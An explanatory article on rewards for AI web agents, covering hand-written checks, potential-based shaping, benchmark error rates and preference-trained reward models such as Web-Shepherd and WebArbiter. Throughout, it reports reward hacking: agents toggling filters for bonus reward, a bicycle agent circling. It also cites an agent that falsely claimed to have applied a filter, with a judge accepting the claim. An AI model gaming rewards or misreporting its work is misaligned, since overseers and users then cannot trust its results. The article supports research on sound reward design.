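# Reward models trained on preferences for web agents, and how well they transfer to new websites and tasks

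## What a reward is for an agent that works on websites

A web agent is a language model that carries out a user's instructions by clicking, typing and scrolling in a web browser. Developers improve web agents partly with rewards, which are numbers that rate what the agent did. A programmer can write rules that compute the reward for one website, but those rules seldom work on another. A reward model is a model, usually a language model, trained to score or rank the agent's actions in place of such rules. Developers often train it on preferences, which are judgements that one action or whole attempt was better than another. Much of its value depends on transfer, meaning whether it stays accurate and useful on websites and tasks that were not in its training data.

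### Buying a chair

Suppose a user opens a shop's home page and tells the agent, "Buy the cheapest black office chair with free delivery." The agent receives the page as a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a text list of the page's elements that browsers also supply to screen readers. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes each entry as giving an element's role (such as a link or button), its text, and properties such as whether it can take keyboard focus. Each element also has a number, so the agent can press an "Add to Cart" button numbered 1582 by issuing the command to click 1582. The list is much more compact than the page's full code, which matters because real pages are large. The pages collected for *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) have an average of 1,135 elements.

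The agent can click, hover, type, press a key, scroll, switch tabs, go to an address or go back. A good attempt at ordering the chair might take eleven actions. The agent types "office chair" in the search box, presses Enter, opens the colour filter, ticks black, ticks free delivery, sorts by price, opens the first result, adds it to the basket, goes to the checkout, confirms the address and places the order. A trajectory is the full sequence of pages the agent sees and actions it takes.

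Some of what decides success never appears on the page. A shop's database holds the stock and the orders, and delivery may be free only above a certain basket total. *WebOperator* (2025), a paper on search methods for web agents, gives database entries and browser cookies as examples of this hidden state. Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action changes an underlying state and the agent sees only part of the result. Anyone who judges the agent from its screenshots has the same limited view. A page that reads "Thank you for your order" is good evidence of an order, but querying the database can confirm that the order exists.

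### Policy, reward and what a reward is for

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose the next action, given the instruction and everything it has observed so far. For a web agent, the policy is a language model and is usually probabilistic, so the agent may tick "black" the first time it sees a results page and click on a sponsored chair the second time it sees the same page.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's model so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, defines the goal as maximising the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and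 1, sets how much later rewards count. The main alternative, training the agent to imitate recorded human attempts, has two weaknesses according to the survey. Sites change after the recording, and a small mistake can take the agent to a page that no recording covers, where further mistakes become likely.

A reward is also useful after training, while the agent runs. In best-of-n selection, the policy proposes n candidate actions at each step, the reward model rates them, and the software executes the one with the highest rating. On the results page, the candidates might be ticking "black", sorting by price and clicking on the sponsored chair. Tree search extends this by exploring several steps ahead and backing out of poor branches. Because the policy does not change, a bad rating spoils only one action or attempt, whereas a bad reward during training can teach the agent to repeat a mistake.

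Speed and cost matter when rewards are used at run time, because every candidate has to be rated, and paid for, while the user waits. In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) put the cost of a tree search over *WebArena*'s 812 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o at about $14,000, at the prices of the time.

### One verdict at the end, or one at every step

An outcome reward is a score for a finished trajectory. It is usually 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, with no reward for the steps in between. In *WebArena*, for example, the reward for a task that involves placing an order depends on whether an order exists at the end. A process reward is a score for each step. Outcome reward models and process reward models are named for the kind of reward they supply.

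Outcome rewards are simpler to define, but the training algorithm must then determine which actions made the difference, a problem called credit assignment. If the agent ticks "dark grey" instead of "black" in the fourth of the eleven actions and does everything else correctly, the attempt earns 0, which doesn't show which action was wrong. If an agent visits three irrelevant pages and then buys the right chair, it earns 1, and the training algorithm reinforces those visits along with the purchase. Over many attempts, the useful actions tend to stand out because they appear more often in successes than in failures, but this takes more attempts as tasks get longer.

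Long tasks also make successes rare. An agent that picks a right action nine times in ten and cannot recover from a wrong one would finish a 10-step task about 35% of the time, a 20-step task 12% of the time and a 40-step task less than 2% of the time. At 40 steps, nearly every attempt earns the same reward of 0, so the agent has hardly anything to learn from. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so these success rates are too low, but the task lengths are realistic. In the tasks that Kim and colleagues gathered, the median attempt took about 5 steps for easy tasks, 9 for medium ones and 20 for hard ones, and some attempts took more than 40. Hu and colleagues give a range of 50 to 200 steps for tasks on graphical interfaces in general.

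One remedy is shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps to the reward at the end. The chair agent might earn 1 for the correct order and 0.1 whenever it applies a relevant filter. This speeds up learning if the extra rewards track real progress. If they don't, the agent can exploit them, for instance by ticking and unticking the same filter to earn 0.1 each time. Hu and colleagues write that sparse rewards hinder learning, while overly dense ones lead to reward hacking, in which the policy collects reward without doing the task.

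A second reason to rate single steps is that some actions can't be undone. In mathematics, a model can write eight solutions and an outcome reward model can pick the best, because the seven rejected solutions use only computing time. Kim and colleagues point out that this method fails for plane tickets, because an agent that makes eight attempts may buy eight non-refundable tickets. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrongly submitted form, which may also be irreversible. On a live site, the reward model therefore has to rate an action before the agent takes it. The process reward model in *WebOperator* does this by using the instruction and the history so far to score each candidate action between 0 and 1 for how productive it is likely to be.

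Kim and colleagues conclude that outcome reward models should not be used in run-time methods for web navigation, which seems too strong. An agent that only looks up the cheapest chair can safely retry. *WebArena*'s sites come with scripts that restore them to their starting state, so repeated attempts do no harm there, and training on an outcome reward remains practical. The objection applies to steps that change something outside the agent's control. If the agent also buys the chair, perhaps one action in eleven is such a step, but that action spends the user's money.

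### Three sources of reward

Hu and colleagues sort the rewards for such agents into rules, verdicts from a general-purpose model, and learned rewards.

A hand-written reward is a program that someone writes for a particular task or site. For the chair, it would query the shop's database for a new order, confirm that the order contains one item, and compare that item with the cheapest black office chair that ships free. This check takes little compute, and anyone can inspect it. But it requires access to the site's internals and a programmer's time for each new kind of task. It can also be wrong. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 *WebArena* tasks and repaired some of their checks.

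A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model, with no special training for the job, that receives the instruction and the agent's steps and judges whether the attempt succeeded or whether the next action helps. Its appeal is that it needs no new code for a new site. Zhang and colleagues note that it has a high cost and tends to reward incorrect actions that come with a fluent explanation. Hand-written rules can also include a prompted model. Some of *WebArena*'s checks, for example, use GPT-4 to decide whether a free-form answer matches the reference, so that "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes" both pass.

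A reward model here is a model trained to judge an agent's work, usually on preferences. A preference pair consists of two candidate actions, or two trajectories, for the same task, with a label marking the better one. On the chair shop's results page, a pair might set "tick free delivery" against "click on the sponsored chair", with the first labelled as better. The label can come from a person, another AI model or a demonstration. Kim and colleagues recorded human experts at work, treated each expert action as the better one, and sampled alternatives from other models as the worse ones. This saves a great deal of labelling, but an alternative may be just as good as the expert's choice (clicking on a search box before typing in it, for example), so they wrote filters to remove such cases.

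Labels from many people are easier to combine when labellers compare actions instead of scoring them, because people can agree on the order but use the scale differently. Two careful people might give "tick free delivery" a 6 and an 8 out of 10 and still agree that it beats the sponsored chair. Comparisons get harder when the options are close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that very similar pairs can produce noisy and expensive labels. A labeller seems to have no clear basis, for instance, for deciding whether the agent should filter by colour first or sort by price first.

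Comparisons also carry less information than scores. Training on them is a form of logistic regression on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predicted preferences. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measurement device. A model trained this way can rank one of five candidate actions first even when all five are bad. A high score on the last step does not by itself show that the agent has ordered the chair.

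### Test sites and three kinds of transfer

Most of the evidence on web agents and their reward models comes from a handful of shared test environments:

- *Mind2Web* contains 2,350 tasks with recorded human demonstrations on 137 real websites. The pages are saved snapshots, so a model predicts the next action and nothing happens on a live site.
- *WebArena* has 812 tasks on working, self-hosted sites: a shop, a forum, a code repository and a content management system, along with tools such as a map.
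- WebArena-Lite is a subset of 165 *WebArena* tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisualAgentBench*, removed the tasks that span several sites, corrected implausible conditions and set a limit of 20 rounds.
- AssistantBench poses 214 time-consuming tasks that draw on more than 525 pages from 258 websites.
- WorkArena tests office work on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT and staff administration. Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *WorkArena*, defined 33 kinds of task with 19,912 variants, and check forms and orders by querying the database.
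- OSWorld covers 369 tasks on a full computer, with desktop programs as well as the web. The project page for XLANG's *OSWorld* lists a corrected version from July 2025 and a version 2.0 from June 2026, so a score means little without the version.

*Mind2Web* also usefully divides transfer into three kinds. Deng and colleagues trained agents on 1,009 of their tasks and held back the rest in three groups.

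The mildest case is a new task on a known site. For example, the training data include purchases from the chair shop, and the test is to return a chair there. The layout and button wording stay the same. *Mind2Web* has 252 test tasks of this kind.

The next test has 177 tasks on new sites of a known kind. The agent now has to buy the chair from a different shop, which may have no filter for free delivery and mention it only in small print. The broad plan of searching, narrowing the results and checking out still works, but the signs of progress look different on the page.

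The hardest case is a new kind of site. For example, a reward model trained on shopping sites must judge an agent booking a medical appointment, where even the overall plan is unfamiliar. For this case, Deng and colleagues held back two whole categories of website, information and services, with 912 tasks on 73 sites.

These labels describe how a test relates to a particular set of training data, so they may not hold for a model trained on different data. Kim and colleagues chose the websites for their training data from *Mind2Web*'s pool. A site that was new to Deng and colleagues' agents may therefore be familiar to the *Web-Shepherd* reward model, even if the test is still called "cross-website".

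## Hand-written rewards and how often they are wrong

Programmers write two main kinds of reward for web agents. Final checks decide whether a finished attempt succeeded, and shaping gives bonuses for progress along the way. A final check can reject a correct attempt or accept a wrong one. Shaping can do harm even when the program computes every bonus correctly, because the bonuses can give an agent more reward for some other behaviour than for finishing the task.

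### Checks on a finished attempt

Most final checks work like those in *WebArena*. For tasks that ask for information, a person writes a reference answer and chooses how to compare the agent's answer with it. *WebArena* requires an exact match when the answer has a standard form, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations. When the wording can vary, it accepts any answer that contains the reference.

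For tasks that change something on a site, a short program finds the relevant content and tests it. One task is to post a question about needing a car in New York on a forum. The program opens the latest post and confirms that its address contains "/f/nyc". It then confirms that the text contains "a car in NYC", so a post that read "Never keep a car in NYC" would pass this test even though it isn't a question. The program finds the text through a name in the forum's code, "submission__inner", so a correct post would fail if the forum's developers changed that name.

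These checks took skilled work. Three authors, all proficient in JavaScript, wrote the programs, and the annotators had to complete each task and inspect the states along the way. Two people annotated every reference answer, and a third settled disagreements. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, which presumably saved some effort.

Some of the tasks are impossible, and the correct reply to them is "N/A". The published success rates imply that these tasks make up about 4% of the benchmark. An agent that always replied "N/A" would therefore score about 4%, close to the 5% that Google's TEXT-BISON-001 model scored. If this check were used as a training reward, it would reinforce giving up.

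*WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark of tedious web tasks, uses the same checks on answers, URLs and page content. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for browsers and other software, evaluates *WebArena* tasks with URL checks, page-content checks and a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges.

### Partial credit for a purchase

A final check can also give partial credit. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon and a single formula that scores any purchase:

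r = r_type × (matched attributes + matched options + price within limit) ÷ (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

The price term is 1 or 0. The factor r_type, between 0 and 1, compares titles and categories, so that butter doesn't score well as a substitute for plant-based meat just because both are "non-GMO". A request for a black ergonomic chair with lumbar support for under $150 has two attributes, one option and a price, so the denominator is 4. A black ergonomic chair at $120 earns 3/4 if its page describes "lower back support" but the shop's data don't list "lumbar support" as an attribute.

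Yao and colleagues measured how much this matters by re-scoring 200 purchases by hand, half from average crowd workers and half from their best workers. They gave credit for synonyms, such as "easy carry" for "lightweight". The formula had underrated the best workers more. Their mean score rose from 81.5 to 89.9 out of 100, while the average workers' rose only from 74.9 to 76.3. Because the hand scoring otherwise followed the same formula, it could reveal scores that were too low but was unlikely to reveal scores that were too high.

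The formula may give too much credit for partial success. A simple program that typed the whole instruction into the search box and bought the first result, without choosing any options, scored 45.6 out of 100 on average, but it fully satisfied the instruction only 9.6% of the time. A user who received the wrong product would probably consider the purchase a failure. *T²PO* (2026), a paper on making reinforcement learning more stable for agents that act over many turns, still uses the formula as the reward at the end of each attempt.

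### Matching a recorded action

Some rewards rate each step by comparing it with what a person did on the same page. Fan, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *WebChain*, recorded 31,725 human attempts on 428 real websites and defined the reward for a step as

r = α × r_type + (1 − α) × r_content

Here r_type is 1 if the agent chose the same type of action as the person, such as a click, and r_content is 1 if the details match. A click matches if it lands inside the rectangle around the element the person clicked, and typed text matches if it contains what the person typed. The weight α sets how much each part counts.

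This reward is easy to compute and gives feedback at every step, but it treats one person's route as the only correct one. Suppose the person ticked "black" and α is 0.5. An agent that ticks "free delivery" first gets 0.5, because it clicked but on a different element. An agent that clicks on the sponsored chair also gets 0.5, so the reward doesn't distinguish a harmless change of order from a mistake. The reward can also be too high. If the person typed "office chair", an agent that types "white office chair" gets full marks because its text contains the required text.

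Zhou and colleagues chose to check the final state partly because a task often has several valid routes. Hu and colleagues write that rewarding only clicks inside the target's rectangle gives a click one pixel outside it the same score as a click off the screen. Some newer rewards for locating elements therefore decline smoothly with distance from the target's centre.

### How a bonus can replace the goal

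The chair agent earns 1 for the correct order and 0.1 each time it ticks a relevant filter, so the eleven-action purchase, which ticks two filters, earns 1.2. Unticking "black" and ticking it again takes two actions and earns another 0.1. With a limit of 30 actions, the agent could do this nine times, still buy the chair, and earn 2.1. With no limit, it could keep toggling the filter and never buy the chair.

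Discounting later rewards does not solve the problem. With γ = 0.99, the direct purchase is worth about 1.1 at the start of the attempt, while toggling "black" forever from the fourth action onwards is worth about 4.9. Yet each individual bonus is correct, since the agent did tick a relevant filter each time.

In the best-known real case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

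### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The programmer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is meant to be higher for states closer to success. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the chair example, let Φ be 0.1 times the number of relevant filters currently ticked, and let γ = 1. Ticking "black" raises the potential from 0 to 0.1, so F = +0.1. Unticking it lowers the potential back to 0, so F = −0.1. The agent therefore earns a total of 0 from ticking and unticking the filter, however often it repeats the cycle.

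The γ in the formula makes the same cancellation work with discounting. If γ = 0.99, ticking adds 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 to the reward. Unticking one step later subtracts 0.1, which is worth 0.099 at the moment of ticking.

Over a whole attempt with γ = 1, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the shaping rewards add up to the final potential minus the starting potential. If an agent could tick two filters, run out of actions and keep its 0.2, it would still be rewarded for failing. For γ = 1, Klassen assumes that every attempt reaches a final state that the agent can't leave, and sets the potential of that state to 0. The chair agent then gains 0.2 for its two filters and loses 0.2 when the attempt ends. A correct order totals 1 and a failure totals 0, as they would without shaping. Shaping changes only the timing of the reward, which can help the agent learn.

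The general proof uses the value of an action, Q\*(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which R is the original reward, E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

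Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. The second equation is therefore the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, and its solution is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). In each state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change. Shaping also lowers the value of every policy by Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is nearly optimal under the original one.

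Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the programmer knows more about the environment. The bonus for ticking filters is such a change.

The theorem does not guarantee that Φ will help the agent learn. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. It would make learning easy, but a programmer who could specify it for every page would have nearly solved the task already. Experiments on the method used rough estimates, such as the distance to the goal on a grid. A poor estimate does not change the optimal policy, but it can still lead the agent to explore in the wrong places. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the benefit also depends on the agent's initial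 value estimates and on the rewards from the task itself.

The theorem also doesn't help with transfer. In a shop without filters, the chair potential is 0 on every page, so shaping adds nothing to the reward. On a site for booking medical appointments, "relevant filters ticked" may be meaningless, and someone has to design a new potential. A learned progress score could fill this role. Because shaping preserves the optimal policy for the original reward, it also preserves any mistake in the final check.

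### How often final checks misjudge an attempt

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) measured those mistakes. They ran four agents on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, for a total of 1,302 attempts. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the open-weight models Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled every attempt for success, unwanted side effects and pointless repetition. On a sample that two people labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time, so the labels are good but not perfect.

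The study compared these labels with the benchmarks' own rules and with 12 prompted judges. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the rule or judge accepted. On the 1,106 attempts in the test set, the rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree of the last page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

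The rules and the GPT-4o judge were each wrong on about one test attempt in seven, but the rules mostly rejected successes while the judge mostly accepted failures. The percentages imply that the rules rejected 130 of the 295 attempts the experts judged successful and accepted 32 failures. The GPT-4o judge rejected only 50 successes but accepted 106 failures.

Accepting a failure during training teaches the agent a mistake, while rejecting a success mostly wastes an attempt. Lù and colleagues therefore treat precision as the main measure, and the rules scored clearly higher on it. But rejected successes do more harm when they follow a pattern. One *WebArena* task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The rule accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park",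 so the correct answer failed. An agent trained on this check would probably learn to give bare names, whether or not users prefer them.

Changing the rule to accept any answer containing "Acadia National Park" would fix this case, but the new rule would also accept an answer that listed every national park in the country. A programmer can see this trade-off by reading one line of code.

The rules also distorted comparisons between agents. On *WebArena*, the experts put Claude's success rate at 55.1% and Qwen's at 33.3%, a gap of 21.8 points. Under the rules, the rates were 30.8% and 29.5%, a gap of only 1.3 points. A developer who relied on the rules could easily miss a real improvement.

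Results varied widely between benchmarks. VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images, and WorkArena++ combines several of WorkArena's office tasks into longer ones. The success counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Successes | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | GPT-4o judge: precision | GPT-4o judge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 119 | 79.0% | 53.8% | 70.2% | 89.1% |
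| VisualWebArena | 79 | 85.2% | 58.2% | 63.0% | 86.1% |
| AssistantBench | 8 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 87.5% |
| WorkArena | 37 | 100.0% | 91.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| WorkArena++ | 52 | 83.3% | 38.5% | 63.0% | 55.8% |

The rules did best on WorkArena, where they can query the database for a form or an order. They did worst on AssistantBench, whose tasks call for written answers from live websites, though eight successes are too few for a firm conclusion. Database access doesn't fully explain the difference, because WorkArena++ runs on the same platform as WorkArena and its rules missed 32 of 52 successes. Its tasks are longer, which may give the rules more details on which to reject a good attempt.

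The judges' errors had other causes. In one WorkArena++ attempt, the agent failed several times to apply a filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this claim. In another attempt, the user asked the agent to buy cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge described it as purchased. The judges were also poor at spotting side effects, and when they reported one, they were right at most 14% of the time. These judges used models from early 2025 or before, and later audits cover newer models.

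### Is a learned reward more robust?

The argument for replacing rules with a learned reward depends on three premises. *AgentRewardBench* provides only indirect evidence about them, because its judges were prompted models rather than reward models trained on preferences.

One premise is that a model responds to meaning, while a rule depends on fixed strings and element names. The Acadia answer, the missed synonyms in *WebShop* and the judges' higher recall are good evidence for this, and a model should work better than a rule when a forum renames part of its code. But a model that reads the agent's explanation can be misled by it, whereas a database query returns the same orders however the agent describes its work. Withholding the explanation would prevent this, though an agent could still learn to produce pages that look like success.

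Another premise is that one reward model can cover many sites. It needs only the pages and the actions, so an outside developer can use it without new code or access to a site's database. However, its accuracy varies by site. The same GPT-4o judge had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena but 63.0% on VisualWebArena. Its failures may also be harder to notice than those of a hand-written rule, because a reward model still returns a plausible score on an unfamiliar site. When a site changes, a rule that can no longer find its element may return nothing or reject every attempt, which somebody is likely to investigate.

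The last premise is that labels cost less than rules. This is likely for varied tasks like *WebArena*'s, where people who could program had to work through every task. Comparing two actions takes less skill, and recorded demonstrations can supply many comparisons at once. But the costs depend on how often a developer can reuse a rule. *WebShop* needed one formula for its whole catalogue, and crowd workers wrote its 12,087 instructions for 15 cents each, or about $1,800 in total. A written rule can score a million attempts for almost nothing, whereas a reward model needs computing power for each one. Good labels can also be expensive, and *AgentRewardBench* needed six specialists to provide them.

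The case for a learned reward is weak when a program can inspect the final state and the task has a precise definition of success. A rule is then precise, takes little compute, is open to inspection, and is hard for the agent to sway with persuasive text. Hu and colleagues also value rules as feedback that people can audit, but warn that rules only approximate the task and that agents can still game them. The case for a learned reward is much stronger for written answers and for sites whose databases the developer cannot access. It is strongest for choosing the next action on a live site, because a final check can only run after the agent has acted, for example by placing an order.

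## How a reward model is trained from preferences between actions

The usual way to train a reward model on preferences predates web agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without a hand-written reward. People watched pairs of clips of the agent, each lasting one or two seconds, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the agent used the network's output as its reward.

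Contractors needed three to five seconds for each comparison. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 900, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour whose reward is hard to write by hand.

### From comparisons to scores

The network gives each action a score, r. To link the scores to people's choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, the probability that a person prefers action a to action b is

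P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) ÷ [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)). Two actions with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the favourite, and the chance for the higher-scoring action approaches 100% as the gap grows. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win. For a clip, r is the sum of the scores of its steps.

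Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. If the person preferred a, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −ln σ(r(a) − r(b))

Suppose that on the chair shop's results page the network currently gives a score of 2.0 to ticking "free delivery" and 0.5 to clicking on the sponsored chair. The predicted probability that a person prefers the filter is then σ(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller prefers the filter and 1.70 if the labeller prefers the sponsored chair. Training raises the score of the preferred action and lowers the other, in proportion to the probability that the network had given to the action the labeller did not prefer. That probability is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so a surprising label changes the network much more than an expected one.

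Mislabelled pairs can therefore produce large losses. If two scores are 6 apart and the label favours the lower one, the loss is 6.0. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 × σ + 0.05, and the loss for the same label falls to about 3.0. Their labellers could also call two clips equally good, which trained the network towards a prediction of 50%, or decline to compare them, which removed the pair. In the web datasets below, every pair has one preferred option.

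They also tested whether it matters when the labels are collected. Normally they collected new comparisons throughout training, as the agent's behaviour changed. When they collected all the labels at the start, the network learned only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. Web-Shepherd, WebArbiter and SurfPRM, the three web reward models described below, all learn from fixed datasets.

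### Who decides that one web action is better

Kim and colleagues built the first dataset for training process reward models for web agents. They started with 50 of *Mind2Web*'s websites that did not block automated browsers. After a three-hour training session, annotators wrote 20 tasks for each site, carried them out and recorded their actions. Project managers threw out 15% of the results, leaving 851 tasks.

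For each recorded step, the researchers sampled five candidate actions from language models, including GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model they had trained on the human recordings. The rules for filtering out valid alternatives were sometimes crude. For example, if the annotator scrolled, the rules counted any other action as wrong, even though a click could also have been a sensible next step.

The paper reports 40,000 preference pairs, but its appendix lists 9,473 human actions and 30,960 rejected ones. The 40,000 therefore appears to be the total number of actions, and the number of pairs about 31,000. Zhang and colleagues, who trained WebArbiter on the same data, count 30,000 pairs. The version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has about 9,460 records, or roughly one for each human action.

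For each label, a person showed that the preferred action can lead to success, but no person judged that the alternative was worse. AI models wrote most of the accompanying text. GPT-4o wrote a checklist of subgoals for each task, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote a "thought" for each human action, explaining why someone would take it. To write this explanation, Qwen used a screenshot from after the action, which a real agent could not see when choosing what to do.

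*PRO-CUA* (2026) trains agents that operate computers, using labels that come entirely from an AI judge. The judge reads the current page and a proposed action, but not the resulting page, and decides whether the action moves the task forward. It can accept two different actions as good, and it can label actions on pages that the agent reached by mistake, which recordings of successful attempts rarely cover.

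The drawback is that the quality of the labels depends on the judge's accuracy. The 10% allowance for random answers doesn't help if a judge makes the same mistake on every site, because the reward model can learn that mistake as a preference. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns that ignoring a labeller's systematic bias can lead to poor inferences about what the labeller wants. Demonstrations have this problem too, because annotators have their own habits.

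### Web-Shepherd: scoring progress on a checklist

Web-Shepherd rates one action at a time. It first writes a checklist, usually of three to five subgoals. The subgoals are deliberately broad. For example, "apply the filters" covers ticking "black" and "free delivery" in either order. For each candidate action, the model then reads the instruction, the page, the earlier steps, the checklist and the agent's thought. It writes a paragraph of feedback and marks each checklist item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No".

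The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to these words. For a checklist of L items, it is

r = (1 ÷ L) × sum over the items of [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

Suppose the chair agent has searched for office chairs and ticked "black". Each cell below shows P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress), calculated with Kim and colleagues' formula from invented probabilities.

| Checklist item | Tick "free delivery" | Click on the sponsored chair |
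|---|---|---|
| Find office chairs | 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.98 | 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.98 |
| Apply the filters | 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.83 | 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.35 |
| Open the cheapest match | 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.10 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Place the order | 0.00 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.03 |
| **Average** | **0.48** | **0.39** |

The filter action scores higher overall, although clicking the sponsored chair scores higher on two items because it opens a product page. The gap is small because both actions get the same credit for the search the agent has already done.

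Using probabilities gives much finer scores than counting the words. Counting allows only nine different scores for a four-item checklist, so ties are likely. With one evaluation per action, the 8-billion-parameter version ranked the human's action first at 67.4% of steps when Kim and colleagues counted the words and at 79.2% when they used the probabilities. Averaging the probabilities over five evaluations raised this to 86.1%.

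Web-Shepherd learns to write the feedback and the marks through the usual next-token prediction, not the Bradley–Terry loss. Kim and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same data, and it did worse, especially on *WebArena*'s sites, which were not in the training data. They think this version did not use the checklist well.

The checklist can also cause errors, because the model writes it from the instruction and the starting address without seeing the page. It may include a filter that the shop doesn't have, and the agent can then never complete that item. Kim and colleagues list invented items among the three most common causes of error. Another is misjudging what an action will lead to, such as giving a low score to a scroll that would have brought the needed information into view.

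The score measures how much of the task is complete, and it still counts items finished in earlier steps. If a developer added the score to the agent's reward at every step, the agent would be rewarded repeatedly for the same search. Rewarding the change in the score, as in potential-based shaping, would avoid this.

### WebArbiter: an argument that ends in a verdict

WebArbiter compares two actions and picks the better one without scoring either. Its input contains the instruction, the accessibility tree, the earlier steps and the two candidate actions, each with the agent's thought. The model summarises the page, writes criteria for this decision, compares the candidates against them and then picks one. To choose among five candidates, the software runs a knockout tournament, which takes four comparisons.

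Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the task was to create a milestone on GitLab, a site for software projects. One candidate action clicked on "Project information" and the other on "Issues", where GitLab keeps milestones. Web-Shepherd favoured the wrong link because its checklist contained the item "Locate Milestone Creation Option in Project Information". WebArbiter generated three criteria, then chose "Issues": a correct element (25%), alignment with the goal (45%) and efficiency (20%). These weights add up to 90%, and those in another published example to 110%. The model generates the weights as part of its argument, and no program uses them to calculate a score.

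Training has two stages. In the first, called distillation, OpenAI's o3 model writes an argument for each of 10,000 pairs, ending with the correct verdict, and WebArbiter learns to reproduce these arguments. The second stage uses reinforcement learning on the remaining 20,000 or so pairs. The smaller Qwen2.5 versions write seven arguments for each pair. An argument earns +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, and training makes arguments with above-average rewards more likely. If five of the seven are right, the average is 0.43, so the right ones are 0.57 above it and the wrong ones 1.43 below. If all seven are right, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the pair. A small penalty helps keep the model close to what it learned in the first stage.

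The reward depends only on the verdict, so a poor argument that reaches the right verdict receives the same reward as a good one. This may be why the first stage, distillation, matters. Zhang and colleagues measured best-of-five accuracy, the share of steps at which the model ranks the correct action above all four alternatives. Reinforcement learning without distillation raised this accuracy from 39.2% to 86.0% on *Mind2Web*, the source of the training sites, but lowered it from 42.8% to 35.8% on *WebArena*. The model had apparently learned patterns that did not hold on other sites. With both stages and the written criteria, it reached 68.7% on *WebArena*.

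WebArbiter can still reason its way to a bad choice. When it compared clicking on GitLab's to-do list with hovering the mouse over it, the model gave the most weight to correctness and safety and chose hovering, which did nothing. The accessibility tree doesn't show how an element responds to hovering.

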